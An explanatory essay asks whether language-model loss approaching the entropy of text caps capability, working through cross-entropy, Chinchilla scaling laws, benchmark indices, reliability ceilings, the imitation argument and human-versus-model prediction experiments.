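# Does language model loss near its entropy floor imply a ceiling on capability?

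## What the loss measures and why it has a floor

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues by assigning a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text. The pretrained model, before any further training, is called a base model. During pretraining, developers repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss, which is an average penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability.

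The loss has a lower limit because writers make choices that the preceding text doesn't determine. Even a perfect predictor would often guess wrong, so the loss cannot fall below the text's entropy, a measure of its randomness. Some people conclude that capability must level off as the loss nears this floor. Others hold that the last small reductions in loss account for much of a model's reasoning and knowledge, or that the floor doesn't limit later training that rewards success on tasks.

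How much this disagreement matters depends on how much pretraining contributes to modern AI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) treats pretraining as the main ingredient and describes the field's other methods as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. Pachocki also wants developers to adopt the loss as a common measure of progress. Anyone who agrees that intelligence comes mainly from pretraining has at least an initial reason to worry about a floor under the loss.

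### Scoring a prediction

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The table below gives invented probabilities for a model that has already seen "I". Each later word, together with the space before it, counts as one token.

| Next token | Probability the model gave it | Surprisal in bits | Surprisal in nats | Length in bytes |
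|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 1/64 | 6 | 4.16 | 7 |
| like | 1/8 | 3 | 2.08 | 5 |
| chocolate | 1/64 | 6 | 4.16 | 10 |
| Total | 1/32,768 | 15 | 10.40 | 22 |

Surprisal is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A token given a probability of 1 has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. The model gave the three words together a probability of 1/64 × 1/8 × 1/64. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, their total surprisal is 6 + 3 + 6 = 15 bits.

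The loss, or cross-entropy, is the average surprisal per token. Here it is 15/3 = 5 bits, or 3.47 nats. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines perplexity as the exponential of the loss in nats, which here is 32. This means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 32 equally likely tokens. Some charts label the loss "log-perplexity".

Loss and perplexity both depend on how the software splits text into tokens. Suppose a second model splits "chocolate" into "choc" and "olate", giving the first piece a probability of 1/32 and the second 1/2. The whole sentence is exactly as probable as before, so the total is still 15 bits, but it is now divided by four tokens instead of three. The loss drops to 3.75 bits and the perplexity to about 13, even though the second model predicts the sentence no better. To compare models with different tokenizers, researchers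 therefore divide the total by the length of the text in bytes. Both models score 15/22, or 0.68 bits per byte.

Bits per byte has a second meaning, as a compression rate. A method known as arithmetic coding can store a long text in almost exactly as many bits as its total surprisal, provided that whoever unpacks the file has the same model. A better predictor makes a smaller file. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, tried this with three sizes of Qwen3, a family of Chinese models with downloadable weights, on a megabyte of English news that appeared after the models did. The ordinary compression program gzip needed about 3 bits per byte. The Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters needed 0.80, the one with 4 billion 0.66, and the one with 14 billion 0.60. (These rates leave out the size of the model itself, which for a single megabyte of news is far larger than the saving.)

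Greene ran the same models on James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, a novel in a largely invented language. The largest model still needed 1.87 bits per byte, three times its rate on the news. Much of that gap must come from the texts, since the same model produced both results.

### Why the loss cannot reach zero

In the last step of the example, suppose that across all text "I really like" continues with "it" half the time, "you" a quarter of the time and "chocolate" a quarter of the time, and that nothing earlier in the document helps predict which. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has a surprisal of 1 bit in half the cases and 2 bits in the other half, so its average surprisal is 1.5 bits, which is the entropy of this source.

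Any other set of probabilities does worse. A model that swaps two of them, putting a quarter on "it" and a half on "you", averages 1.75 bits. A model that puts 98% on "it", the most common word, and 1% on each of the others does well half the time and very badly the rest, for an average of 3.34 bits. Both averages include the same 1.5 bits, to which the first model's error adds 0.25 and the second's adds 1.84.

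The general result takes three lines. Write P(y) for the true probability that token y follows a given context and Q(y) for the probability the model gives it, and let the sums run over all tokens:

loss = −Σ P(y) log Q(y)

loss = −Σ P(y) log P(y) + Σ P(y) log [P(y)/Q(y)]

loss = entropy of the source + divergence of the model from the source

The second line only adds and subtracts the same quantity, Σ P(y) log P(y). Its first sum is the entropy, and its second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The divergence is never negative, because the natural logarithm of any positive number t is at most t − 1. Minus the divergence is Σ P(y) log [Q(y)/P(y)], which is therefore at most Σ P(y) [Q(y)/P(y) − 1]. This last sum cannot exceed zero, since the probabilities in P sum to one and those in Q sum to no more than one. The divergence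 equals zero only when Q matches P everywhere. Averaging over all contexts, in proportion to how often each occurs, gives the same identity for a whole body of text.

Training can only change Q, and the entropy does not depend on Q. More parameters, more data or a better architecture can shrink the divergence towards zero but cannot reduce the entropy. The divergence is called the reducible loss because a better model could still remove it.

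The floor depends on the source of the text and the amount of context. If the page before "I really like" describes a visit to a sweet shop, "chocolate" becomes more likely and the entropy at that point may well fall. On average, extra context can lower the entropy but never raise it. The identity also applies only to fresh text. A model that has memorised a document can predict it with a loss close to zero, so researchers measure loss on held-out text or on training data the model is seeing for the first time.

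### The Chinchilla formula

Nobody knows the true probabilities behind human writing, so nobody can calculate the entropy of text directly. Researchers can train many models of different sizes and work out where the loss seems to be heading. The best-known attempt is by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens of text, and fitted one formula to the final losses:

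L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

L is the loss in nats per token, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. A formula of this kind is called a scaling law, and this one is usually known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model the team built to test its conclusions.

The three terms come from comparing three predictors. The ideal predictor has a loss equal to the entropy of the text. The best possible network with N parameters has a higher loss because it is finite, and the difference is A/N^0.34. The network that training produces after one pass over D tokens has a loss B/D^0.28 higher than the best network of its size. So E stands for the entropy in the identity above, and the other two terms together stand for the divergence.

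E is meant to represent the entropy of text, but it is estimated as the level the fitted loss curve approaches, and the data constrain it only indirectly. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, got 1.82 when they refitted the formula to points recovered from one of the original plots. Some earlier scaling laws had no such constant, which implied that the loss would eventually go to zero. According to *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, a series on the theory behind these laws, leaving it out also biased the estimates of how fast the loss falls.

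E is also specific to one mixture of text and one tokenizer. Chinchilla scored 0.34 bits per byte on computer code from GitHub, 0.67 on general web pages and 0.87 on film subtitles, and there is no reason to expect their entropies to be more alike. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) point out in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's recently published losses come from held-out data in the company's own codebase. Those losses should not be compared with a floor of 1.69.

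For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a parameter term of 0.083 nats and a data term of 0.163. The reducible loss is about 0.25 nats out of a total of 1.94, so by this estimate 87% of the loss was already irreducible in 2022.

Making the model ten times larger and training it on ten times as much text raises the training computation a hundredfold, from about 6 × 10^23 operations to 6 × 10^25, because training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. The parameter term shrinks by a factor of 10^0.34, or 2.19, and the data term by 10^0.28, or 1.91.

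| Parameters | Training tokens | Parameter term | Data term | Reducible loss | Total loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 | 1.937 | 6.9 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.124 | 1.814 | 6.1 |
| No limit | No limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.690 | 5.4 |

The reducible loss halves. The total falls by about 6%. Another hundredfold increase in computation would halve the reducible loss again, to 0.062, and take a little over 3% off the total. Even unlimited computation would bring the total only 13% below Chinchilla's. (All of this stretches the formula well past the runs behind it, none of which had much more than 16 billion parameters.)

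The rate at which loss approaches its floor is less fixed than the floor's existence. Hoffmann and colleagues compare their exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, with the value of 1/2 that theory suggests for simpler networks and idealised training, and they urge developers to look for methods that raise them. If both exponents were 1/2, a tenfold increase in both parameters and data would cut the reducible loss by a factor of more than three, but the total loss still could not fall below E.

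It is hard to tell from these numbers whether a hundredfold increase in computation achieved a lot or a little. The increase cut the total loss by 6% and the reducible part by half. Both figures are correct, and the loss alone gives no reason to prefer either as a measure of what the model can do.

A fall in loss and a gain in exam score are different kinds of quantity, and nothing in the formula converts one into the other. Hoffmann and colleagues' own comparison of two models is an example. Chinchilla was trained with the same amount of computation as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many parameters and about a fifth of the training text. On WikiText-103, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, Gopher had a perplexity of 7.75 and Chinchilla 7.16, which is a fall in loss of about 4%. On MMLU, a test of exam-style questions in 57 subjects where guessing gets 25%, Gopher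 scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. Some of the fall in loss may have come from Chinchilla's larger training set including more of the test articles, and one pair of models proves little.

### From loss to capability

A base model continues text, so developers train it further to answer questions or carry out tasks. Part of this post-training is still prediction, on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model instead makes its own attempts at a problem, and a checker scores them, for instance by running a program against tests or comparing a result with the known solution. Training then makes the successful kinds of attempt more probable. The score doesn't depend on matching a given text, so a program that passes its tests scores well even if its wording would have been improbable in a human document.

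According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training helps the model access it, and the software around the model lets the model use it. Others give RL a larger role. Either way, the cross-entropy identity describes how well a model predicts a text source, and RL has a different objective.

Capability needs a measure of its own. Single benchmarks are poor for following progress over years, because the best models eventually score close to 100% and the test can no longer tell them apart. The research group Epoch AI combines many of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. The approach, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles the statistics that let examiners compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark a difficulty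 D and a slope α, and the expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply scores rise with capability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, on which a model with an ECI of 140 should score 25% and a model at 150 should score 72%. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the overlapping results, then sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

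Two models fix the ECI scale, so only differences between scores are meaningful. A 6% rise in ECI would be as meaningless as a 6% rise in a Celsius temperature, so the percentages in the Chinchilla example have no counterpart here. The formula also has no term like E, so a better model can get a higher score as long as someone supplies harder benchmarks. Epoch AI fits the index to benchmark scores alone, with no assumptions about computation or release date, so comparing it with loss is not circular. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) makes that comparison for 19 models. However, the two numbers describe different stages of a model's development, because the loss is measured on the base model and the ECI score on the finished product, after RL.

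A language model can have a high loss and still be very capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z but could still be extremely capable. Such a model would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero. Because the loss on a token is minus the logarithm of its probability, the model's loss and perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite.

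Suppose that, for a fixed source of text and amount of context, a model's reducible loss is small compared with its total loss, such as 0.12 nats out of 1.81. The identity by itself implies only that further pretraining cannot lower the average loss on that text by more than 0.12 nats per token. It does not limit how much more capable models can become through further pretraining or through RL on top of it. The 0.12 nats is an average over every token in the source, including commas. The model could be slightly imprecise on every token, or it could match the source's distribution exactly on nineteen tokens in twenty and lose an extra 2.4 nats or so on the twentieth. The average would be the same whether that twentieth token was a character's surname or the deciding step of a proof.

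## The case that the floor is a ceiling

The argument that capability must level off has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Pretraining makes a model more capable only by lowering its loss.
2. The loss cannot fall below the entropy of the text.
3. Each further reduction in loss takes more computation than the one before.
4. Capability rises in proportion to the fall in loss, so small reductions bring small gains.
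5. Capability therefore levels off as the loss nears its floor.

Premise 2 follows from the identity in the previous section, and nobody in this debate disputes it. Premise 1 is true of base models but leaves out RL, so at most the argument limits what pretraining can contribute. Most of the disagreement is about premises 3 and 4.

### The cost of lowering the loss

The philosopher Toby Ord gives a stark version of premise 3 in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He uses scaling laws that OpenAI researchers fitted in 2020, in which loss is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05. Halving the loss therefore takes about a million (2^20) times as much computation. If accuracy is measured as 1/loss, the computation needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as the 11th and the number of parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable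 if the resources it needed grew that steeply.

From GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4, each model was visibly better than the last, and each step took about 70 times as much computation. Ord remarks that in most other fields, people who kept needing that many more resources for a visible improvement would conclude that their approach was failing.

Better algorithms partly offset the need for more computation. Ord cites estimates that each year developers were using about four times as much computation, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three. Ord argues that such improvements leave the exponent of 20 unchanged and shrink only the constant in front of it. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) gives efficiency a larger role. It treats the computation in a scaling law as an abstract amount of work. Diminishing returns mean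 that further gains take more and more of this work, but developers can offset the increase by doing it more efficiently. At the rates Ord cites, effective computation would grow 12-fold a year and a millionfold in under six years, but actual computation would still have to grow more than 2,000-fold in that time.

Ord is describing a limit on budgets. Ord's essay calls the scaling laws proof of "poor but predictable scaling" and allows that the practical effects of AI may grow much faster than the technical measures. That is milder than one reader's summary, in *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, that progress will soon stall unless AI speeds up AI research or someone finds a new way to scale. In a later discussion, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord is neutral on whether the pretraining laws will continue to hold, but argues that inputs cannot keep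 growing exponentially forever, so each kind of scaling has limited time left. New kinds may replace old ones, and Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027.

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, reach a harsher conclusion from the same 2020 laws, that scaling cannot feasibly make language models reliable enough for scientific work. They compare language models with computer simulations, where researchers judge a method by how fast its error falls as computation increases. Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity from random samples, need 100 times the computation to cut the error tenfold, and scientists already find that hard to accept. Coveney and Succi treat a language model's loss as its error and round its scaling exponent up to 0.1, so a tenfold cut takes 10^10 times the resources. With the exponent of 0.05 for computation, it takes 10^20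 times as much.

They also suggest why the exponents are so low. In their account, a network learns by turning inputs that follow a bell curve into outputs with heavier tails, where rare, extreme values matter more. A heavy-tailed distribution takes far more data to estimate accurately. Larger datasets also contain more chance correlations, which crowd out the real ones.

The weak point is the comparison between loss and error, as Coveney and Succi acknowledge. Zero error would mean a perfect answer, but zero loss isn't obviously the right target for a language model. They therefore call the loss a "pseudo-metric" and warn that a falling loss needn't mean better answers. But then a slowly falling loss needn't mean slowly improving answers either, which removes much of the support for their conclusion about scientific reliability. They also leave out reasoning models, which developers train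 with RL to work through a problem before answering. They find no wall so far, defining one as the point where extra resources start making results worse, and they regard the debate about whether that will happen as "comparatively marginal" next to the cost.

Neither calculation includes a floor, because the 2020 laws have none, and adding one changes the results. On the Chinchilla formula, no amount of computation could halve Chinchilla's total loss, because half of that loss is far below the fitted floor. But halving the reducible loss requires a hundredfold increase in computation, which would take less than two years if computation grew 12-fold a year. Cutting it to a tenth would require an increase of about five millionfold. The returns look hopeless if capability depends on the total loss, but much better if it depends on the reducible loss.

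Premise 3 is true on any of these figures, but it was just as true when GPT-3 and then GPT-4 replaced GPT-2. *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* points out that returns have always diminished, so a real slowdown would mean results worse than the known power law predicts.

### A ceiling for each task

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a ceiling that no amount of computation can raise. Call the prompt X and the target output Y. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the target before anyone reads the prompt, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference, I(X;Y), is the information the prompt carries about the target. The reliability ceiling is the fraction of the original uncertainty that the prompt removes:

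R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y) = 1 − H(Y|X) / H(Y)

Suppose an assistant must book the meeting room a colleague has in mind. There are four rooms, all equally likely, so H(Y) is 2 bits. The colleague's message mentions the third floor, which has two of the four. One bit of uncertainty remains, and R* is 1/2.

The proof relies on the fact that the model sees only the prompt. For anyone who already knows the prompt, the model's output Ŷ adds no information about the target, so I(Ŷ;Y|X) = 0. The information that prompt and output together carry about the target can then be split in two ways:

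I(X,Ŷ;Y) = I(X;Y) + I(Ŷ;Y|X) = I(X;Y)

I(X,Ŷ;Y) = I(Ŷ;Y) + I(X;Y|Ŷ) ≥ I(Ŷ;Y)

It follows that I(Ŷ;Y) ≤ I(X;Y), which is the data processing inequality. Dividing both sides by H(Y) gives the ceiling. The proof doesn't depend on the model's size or design.

Extra context can raise the ceiling. If the assistant can also read the colleague's calendar, which names the room, the last bit of uncertainty disappears and R* rises to 1. In general, new context C raises the ceiling by I(C;Y|X)/H(Y), which is never negative. Majumdar uses this to explain why models do better with retrieved documents, worked examples and tools. But some gaps are permanent. If the colleague would choose between the two rooms on a whim, no document contains the missing bit and the ceiling stays at 1/2.

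Tasks therefore differ in how high their ceilings are. For arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified code, the prompt determines the answer and R* is 1. Factual questions, medical diagnosis and code with a vague specification can in principle reach 1 with enough context. Creative writing and open-ended advice cannot, because what counts as right depends partly on taste. Majumdar finds some sign of this in benchmark results. On most of the writing benchmarks, the best models bunch together well below the maximum score, while on the mathematics benchmarks where they bunch together, the top scores are almost perfect. (Inconsistent marking of the writing could produce the same pattern.)

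The entropy floor is H(Y|X) averaged over the tasks in the training mixture, but it doesn't directly set a ceiling on capability, as code shows. Many different programs meet the same specification, with different variable names and layouts, so the text of a program has entropy well above zero even when the specification is complete. But if the task is to pass the tests, those differences don't matter and, as Majumdar notes, R* is 1, so perfect performance is possible even when the floor on loss is high.

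Even where R* is below 1, it limits how well a model can match a particular target, which isn't the same as the quality of its output. In the example of the whim, the colleague might be equally happy with either room. Likewise, the ceiling for poetry limits how well a model can guess which poem a certain writer would have produced, without limiting how good the model's own poem can be.

Majumdar adds a second limit, for long outputs. Suppose each token has a probability of at least ε of making the output unacceptable, and nothing later can repair it. The chance that an output of L tokens is acceptable is then at most e^(−εL). If ε is 0.1%, the limit for 1,000 tokens is 37%. A checker that catches mistakes early slows the decline, and checking works better for code than for poetry because most errors in code show up close to where they occur. The assumption that later text never repairs an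 earlier mistake is strong, and it fits a model that writes its answer straight out much better than one that drafts and corrects its work first.

Majumdar thinks both sides are partly right about whether language models are hitting a wall, because scaling moves different tasks towards different ceilings. For tasks with a ceiling of 1, the theorem gives no reason to expect a plateau below perfect performance. The theorem also doesn't account for difficulty. A short sum and an unproved theorem can both have an R* of 1, because in each case the question determines the answer, however much work it takes to find.

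### The comparison with efficiency

An electric motor can never be more than 100% efficient. Raising its efficiency from 90% to 95% halves the waste but produces only 5.6% more work from the same current. By analogy, dividing the fitted floor by the loss gives Chinchilla an "efficiency" of 1.69/1.94, or 87%, which a perfect model could improve by only 15%. If the loss has a floor of 1.69, Ord's measure of accuracy, 1/loss, also has a limit, 1/1.69.

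The comparison works for motors because useful output is proportional to efficiency. Premise 4 assumes the same of language models, but a quantity with a maximum can also track one without a maximum, as benchmark scores do. On Epoch AI's curve for ARC-AGI, the score rises from 25% at an ECI of 140 to 72% at 150, 95% at 160 and 99% at 170. Equal steps in capability add 47 points, then 23, then 4, so someone who watched only the score would think progress had almost stopped.

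The loss could behave in either way. Two simple formulas, in which a and b are positive constants, show the difference:

capability = a − b × L

capability = a − b × log(L − E)

Under the first formula, capability depends on the total loss and has a maximum. The next hundredfold increase in computation would yield about half of the improvement still available from pretraining, and the one after it about a quarter. Under the second formula, each halving of the reducible loss adds the same amount of capability, so each hundredfold increase yields roughly the same gain, even when the total loss has almost stopped moving. Both formulas are consistent with the entropy identity, so choosing between them requires measurements of real models.

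The second formula can't hold all the way to the entropy floor, since it gives a perfect predictor infinite capability. A perfect predictor of human text would have some finite level of ability, and further pretraining on that text could not improve its predictions. In that sense a ceiling exists, and its height depends on what perfect prediction would require.

### The imitation argument

One common argument is that a perfect predictor of human text would be only as able as the humans who wrote it, because models learn from what people have written. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* recounts a conversation in which someone made this argument, but rejects it. The argument doesn't depend on diminishing returns.

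The argument is partly correct. If a model's probabilities match the source exactly, its samples have the same statistics as the source. Its proofs would contain mistakes as often as human proofs do, and its typical essay would be as good as a typical human essay. If a model is trained only on prediction and then left to write freely, there is no reason to expect it to do better.

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, replies that predicting a text can take far more ability than writing it. For example, a web page might list the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. The author only had to choose two primes and multiply them, but a predictor is given the product first and has to factor it. For large enough numbers, no person can do this, and neither can any known method on an ordinary computer. The product determines the primes, so if the smaller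 always comes first, their tokens have no entropy and add nothing to the floor. A model that reached the floor would therefore have to factor the numbers.

The same asymmetry occurs in more ordinary writing. Predicting the results section of a scientific paper well means anticipating the outcome of the experiment. People spend days revising a text that a model must predict in one pass, token by token. Predicting a person's mistakes requires knowing which ones that person makes, but it doesn't require being prone to them. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human.

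Some commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected to that last step. They argued that human tasks also leave room for improvement beyond human ability, since smarter people do them better, and that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss a real, limited system will reach. Yudkowsky accepted the narrower reading that the objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model passes human level. That reading is enough to answer the imitation argument, but it leaves open whether training will find those improvements. A model that has them may still need prompting or further training before they show in its writing.

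Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a related reply to people who dismiss models as mere predictors. It argues that human brains are also predictors at the same level of description, since they constantly predict their next sensory input, yet nobody infers from this that people can only predict.

Models had passed people at the prediction task itself by 2022. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to guess successive tokens in passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and showed them the right answer after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, people were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice made little difference. Seven people guessed more than 500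 tokens each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

Some of the gap may have arisen because people don't naturally think in tokens. When the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, about 62% of the total, the gap narrowed considerably.

The game didn't measure loss, because a single guess isn't a probability. Nobody can assign probabilities to 50,000 possible tokens, so Shlegeris and colleagues ran a second experiment with 54 people. Each question showed a passage and two possible next tokens, one real and one generated by GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. The player chose one of 11 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that a given token was the real one. Each answer gives a ratio r between the player's probability for some token x and for the real token y. The ratios for all possible tokens, including y itself, add up to 1 divided by the probability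 of y, so

probability of y = 1 / Σ r(x, y)

The researchers estimated this sum from a small sample of tokens. By their estimate, people had a higher perplexity than GPT-2 small. The estimate is rough because it covers only 120 tokens of real text and some players found the scoring confusing. People are also bad at stating calibrated probabilities, which would raise their measured perplexity even if they understood the text perfectly.

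Later work suggests that much of the models' advantage is memory. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) note that a child has met at most about 100 million words by the age of 12, while models such as Llama 3 train on as many as 15 trillion. A model is far more likely than a typical reader to predict "Tupelo" as Elvis Presley's birthplace, and it can recall an exact word from many pages earlier. Until about 2022, models that predicted text better also gave better estimates of which words slow human readers down. Since then, better predictors have given worse estimates, and larger models differ from people especially in how easily they predict proper names. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) also notes that stored knowledge may account for the 2022 result, and that a good predictor may still be bad at planning. The experiments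 show that models can predict text better than humans do, but they are weak evidence about reasoning.

They also cast doubt on premise 4. GPT-2 small predicted web text better than people did, yet people write much more coherently than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones and use clues that have no bearing on whether a text makes sense. A model can therefore have a low loss but little ability at other tasks. This compares people with machines, and loss and capability might still be closely correlated within a single family of models. But the premises that still hold, 2, 3 and (for base models) 1, limit only the loss. The conclusion also requires capability to change at a roughly constant rate with total loss, and Ord, Majumdar, and Coveney and Succi don't show that it does.

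## The case that small loss gains carry large capability gains

Most people who reject the idea of a ceiling think capability depends on the reducible loss, or on the loss at a small share of important tokens. Either of these can fall a great deal while the total loss barely changes.

### A few tokens inside an average

Suppose a new model gives the same probabilities as its predecessor on 99% of tokens, but raises the probability of the correct token from 0.1 to 0.9 on the remaining 1%. The loss on each of those tokens falls by ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2 nats, but the average over all tokens falls by only 0.022 nats, about 1% of Chinchilla's total loss. When sampled at those positions, the new model produces the correct token nine times in ten, up from one in ten.

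The same 0.022-nat fall in loss can also come from raising the probability of every correct token by 2.2%, for instance from 0.500 to 0.511, which nobody reading the model's output would notice. The size of the fall doesn't show whether the improvement was spread evenly like this.

The best-known argument that the rare tokens matter is *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen wrote soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3. It follows a model through training and describes what the model has learned at each level of loss.

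| Loss in bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing, so every byte is equally likely |
| About 5 | How often letters and spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, and how punctuation and plurals work |
| Below 3 | Which words tend to appear near each other |
| About 2 | Enough about word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | Enough to sound human for a few sentences |
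| About 0.7 | As much as a person knows, on Gwern's estimate |

A language model easily removes the first few bits of loss, but at that point it still writes gibberish. Later reductions are much smaller and harder to achieve. One of Gwern's examples is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model with no grasp of gendered pronouns might give "he" and "she" equal probabilities, which adds one bit to its loss. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, that is only 0.014 bits per character, although any reader would spot the wrong pronoun at once. When a story describes someone as alive and ten sentences later as dead, the mistake adds even less to the average loss. Gwern infers that the last bits are the "deepest", because a model can remove them only by getting causes, common sense and people's intentions right.

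Gwern compares this with human decisions. Almost everyone can pick up a mug or climb stairs without an accident. People differ mainly in rare choices, and a single bad one among millions can put someone in prison. A small average improvement in decisions is worth a lot if it comes from making those rare choices better.

The human score of 0.7 in the last row of the table has not held up well as a marker of understanding. Gwern asked how anyone could deny that a model below 0.7 understood everything, if it predicted every text as well as a person does. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that Greene tested scored 0.60 bits per byte on fresh English news (a byte is nearly always one character). The comparison is loose because recent news and the texts behind the human estimate may differ in difficulty. But the guessing experiments of 2022 support the same conclusion, since even GPT-2 small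 seemed to predict web text better than people did. Part of the gap between early models and 0.7 must therefore have come from something other than reasoning, such as memory for names and phrases.

The essay also says that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number is in bits and the second in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the fall was closer to a quarter, though the two losses come from different datasets. If anything, the correction helps Gwern's case, because a smaller fall accompanied the abilities that made GPT-3 famous.

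Gwern had doubts about the argument before GPT-3. He agreed that a model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but thought training might never reach a loss that low. It might need more text than exists, or the model might use up its capacity memorising facts and never learn to reason. GPT-3 persuaded Gwern that training does reach it in practice. Gwern answers "I don't know" when the essay's question-and-answer section asks what a further 30% fall in loss would bring.

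### Differences that add up over a text

Loss is averaged per token, so a small difference adds up over a long document. A difference of 0.01 nats per token comes to 100 nats over 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long article. The better model gives the article a probability e^100 times as high, or more than 10^43 times as high.

Barnett and Besiroglu used this method in 2023 to forecast when AI would become transformative, and *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains it. A judge reads a stream of text written by either a person or a model. For each token, the judge compares how likely the person and the model were to write it, and multiplies the running odds by the ratio of the two probabilities. The judge stops once the odds reach 10 to 1.

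On average, each token of human text moves the logarithm of the odds by the divergence of the model from the person, which is the reducible loss. So

tokens needed ≈ ln 10 / (L − E)

For Chinchilla's estimated reducible loss of 0.247 nats, an ideal judge needs about 9 tokens. At 0.124 nats the judge needs 19, and at 0.01 nats 230. Each halving of the reducible loss doubles the length of text over which the model can pass as human. (If the model wrote the text, the exact rate is a slightly different divergence, but the two are close when the model is good.)

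Real judges need more text than an ideal judge because they don't know the exact probabilities. Liu estimates how much more from "Human or Not?", an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a machine. Players were right 60–70% of the time after seeing about 30 to 50 tokens, which implies 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. A Chinchilla-type formula gives GPT-4 a reducible loss of 0.14 nats per token, so the players needed about 5 to 14 times as much text as an ideal judge. The estimate is rough because the game used several models and Liu had a usable training-compute figure only for GPT-4.

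Passing for a human writer demonstrates more capability when the text is hard to write. If expert reviewers could not tell a model's scientific papers from human ones, the model would be able to do whatever writing such papers requires. In January 2024, Liu calculated that reaching this point purely by scaling up a GPT model would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output, and concluded that the first artificial general intelligence would almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT. Small differences in loss add up over a long paper, so a small improvement can be valuable, but a remaining gap of even 0.01 nats per token is enough to distinguish the model's paper from a human one.

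But passing as human is a stricter test than being capable. An ideal judge would need only a page or two to catch a model that never used the letter Z, however good the model's science was. OpenAI's models have already solved a series of long-standing open problems in mathematics, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026). Nobody spent centuries of world output on those models. Liu's calculation leaves out reasoning before answering, which probably accounts for part of the difference. So the total over a document measures how easily a perfect judge could tell two writers apart, and it may be weak evidence of which writer is more able.

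### Longer tasks

Small gains in accuracy affect tasks with many steps more directly. If a model gets each step right with probability p and a single mistake ruins the task, as in Majumdar's limit on long outputs, its chance of finishing n steps is p^n. It finishes a task of ln(1/2)/ln(p) steps half the time.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Chance of finishing 1,000 steps | Length finished half the time |
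|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Raising a model's per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to its score on a single-step test, but makes the task it can complete at a given success rate ten times longer. If the model also assigns these probabilities to the correct step, its surprisal at that step falls by 0.009 nats, from 0.010 to 0.001.

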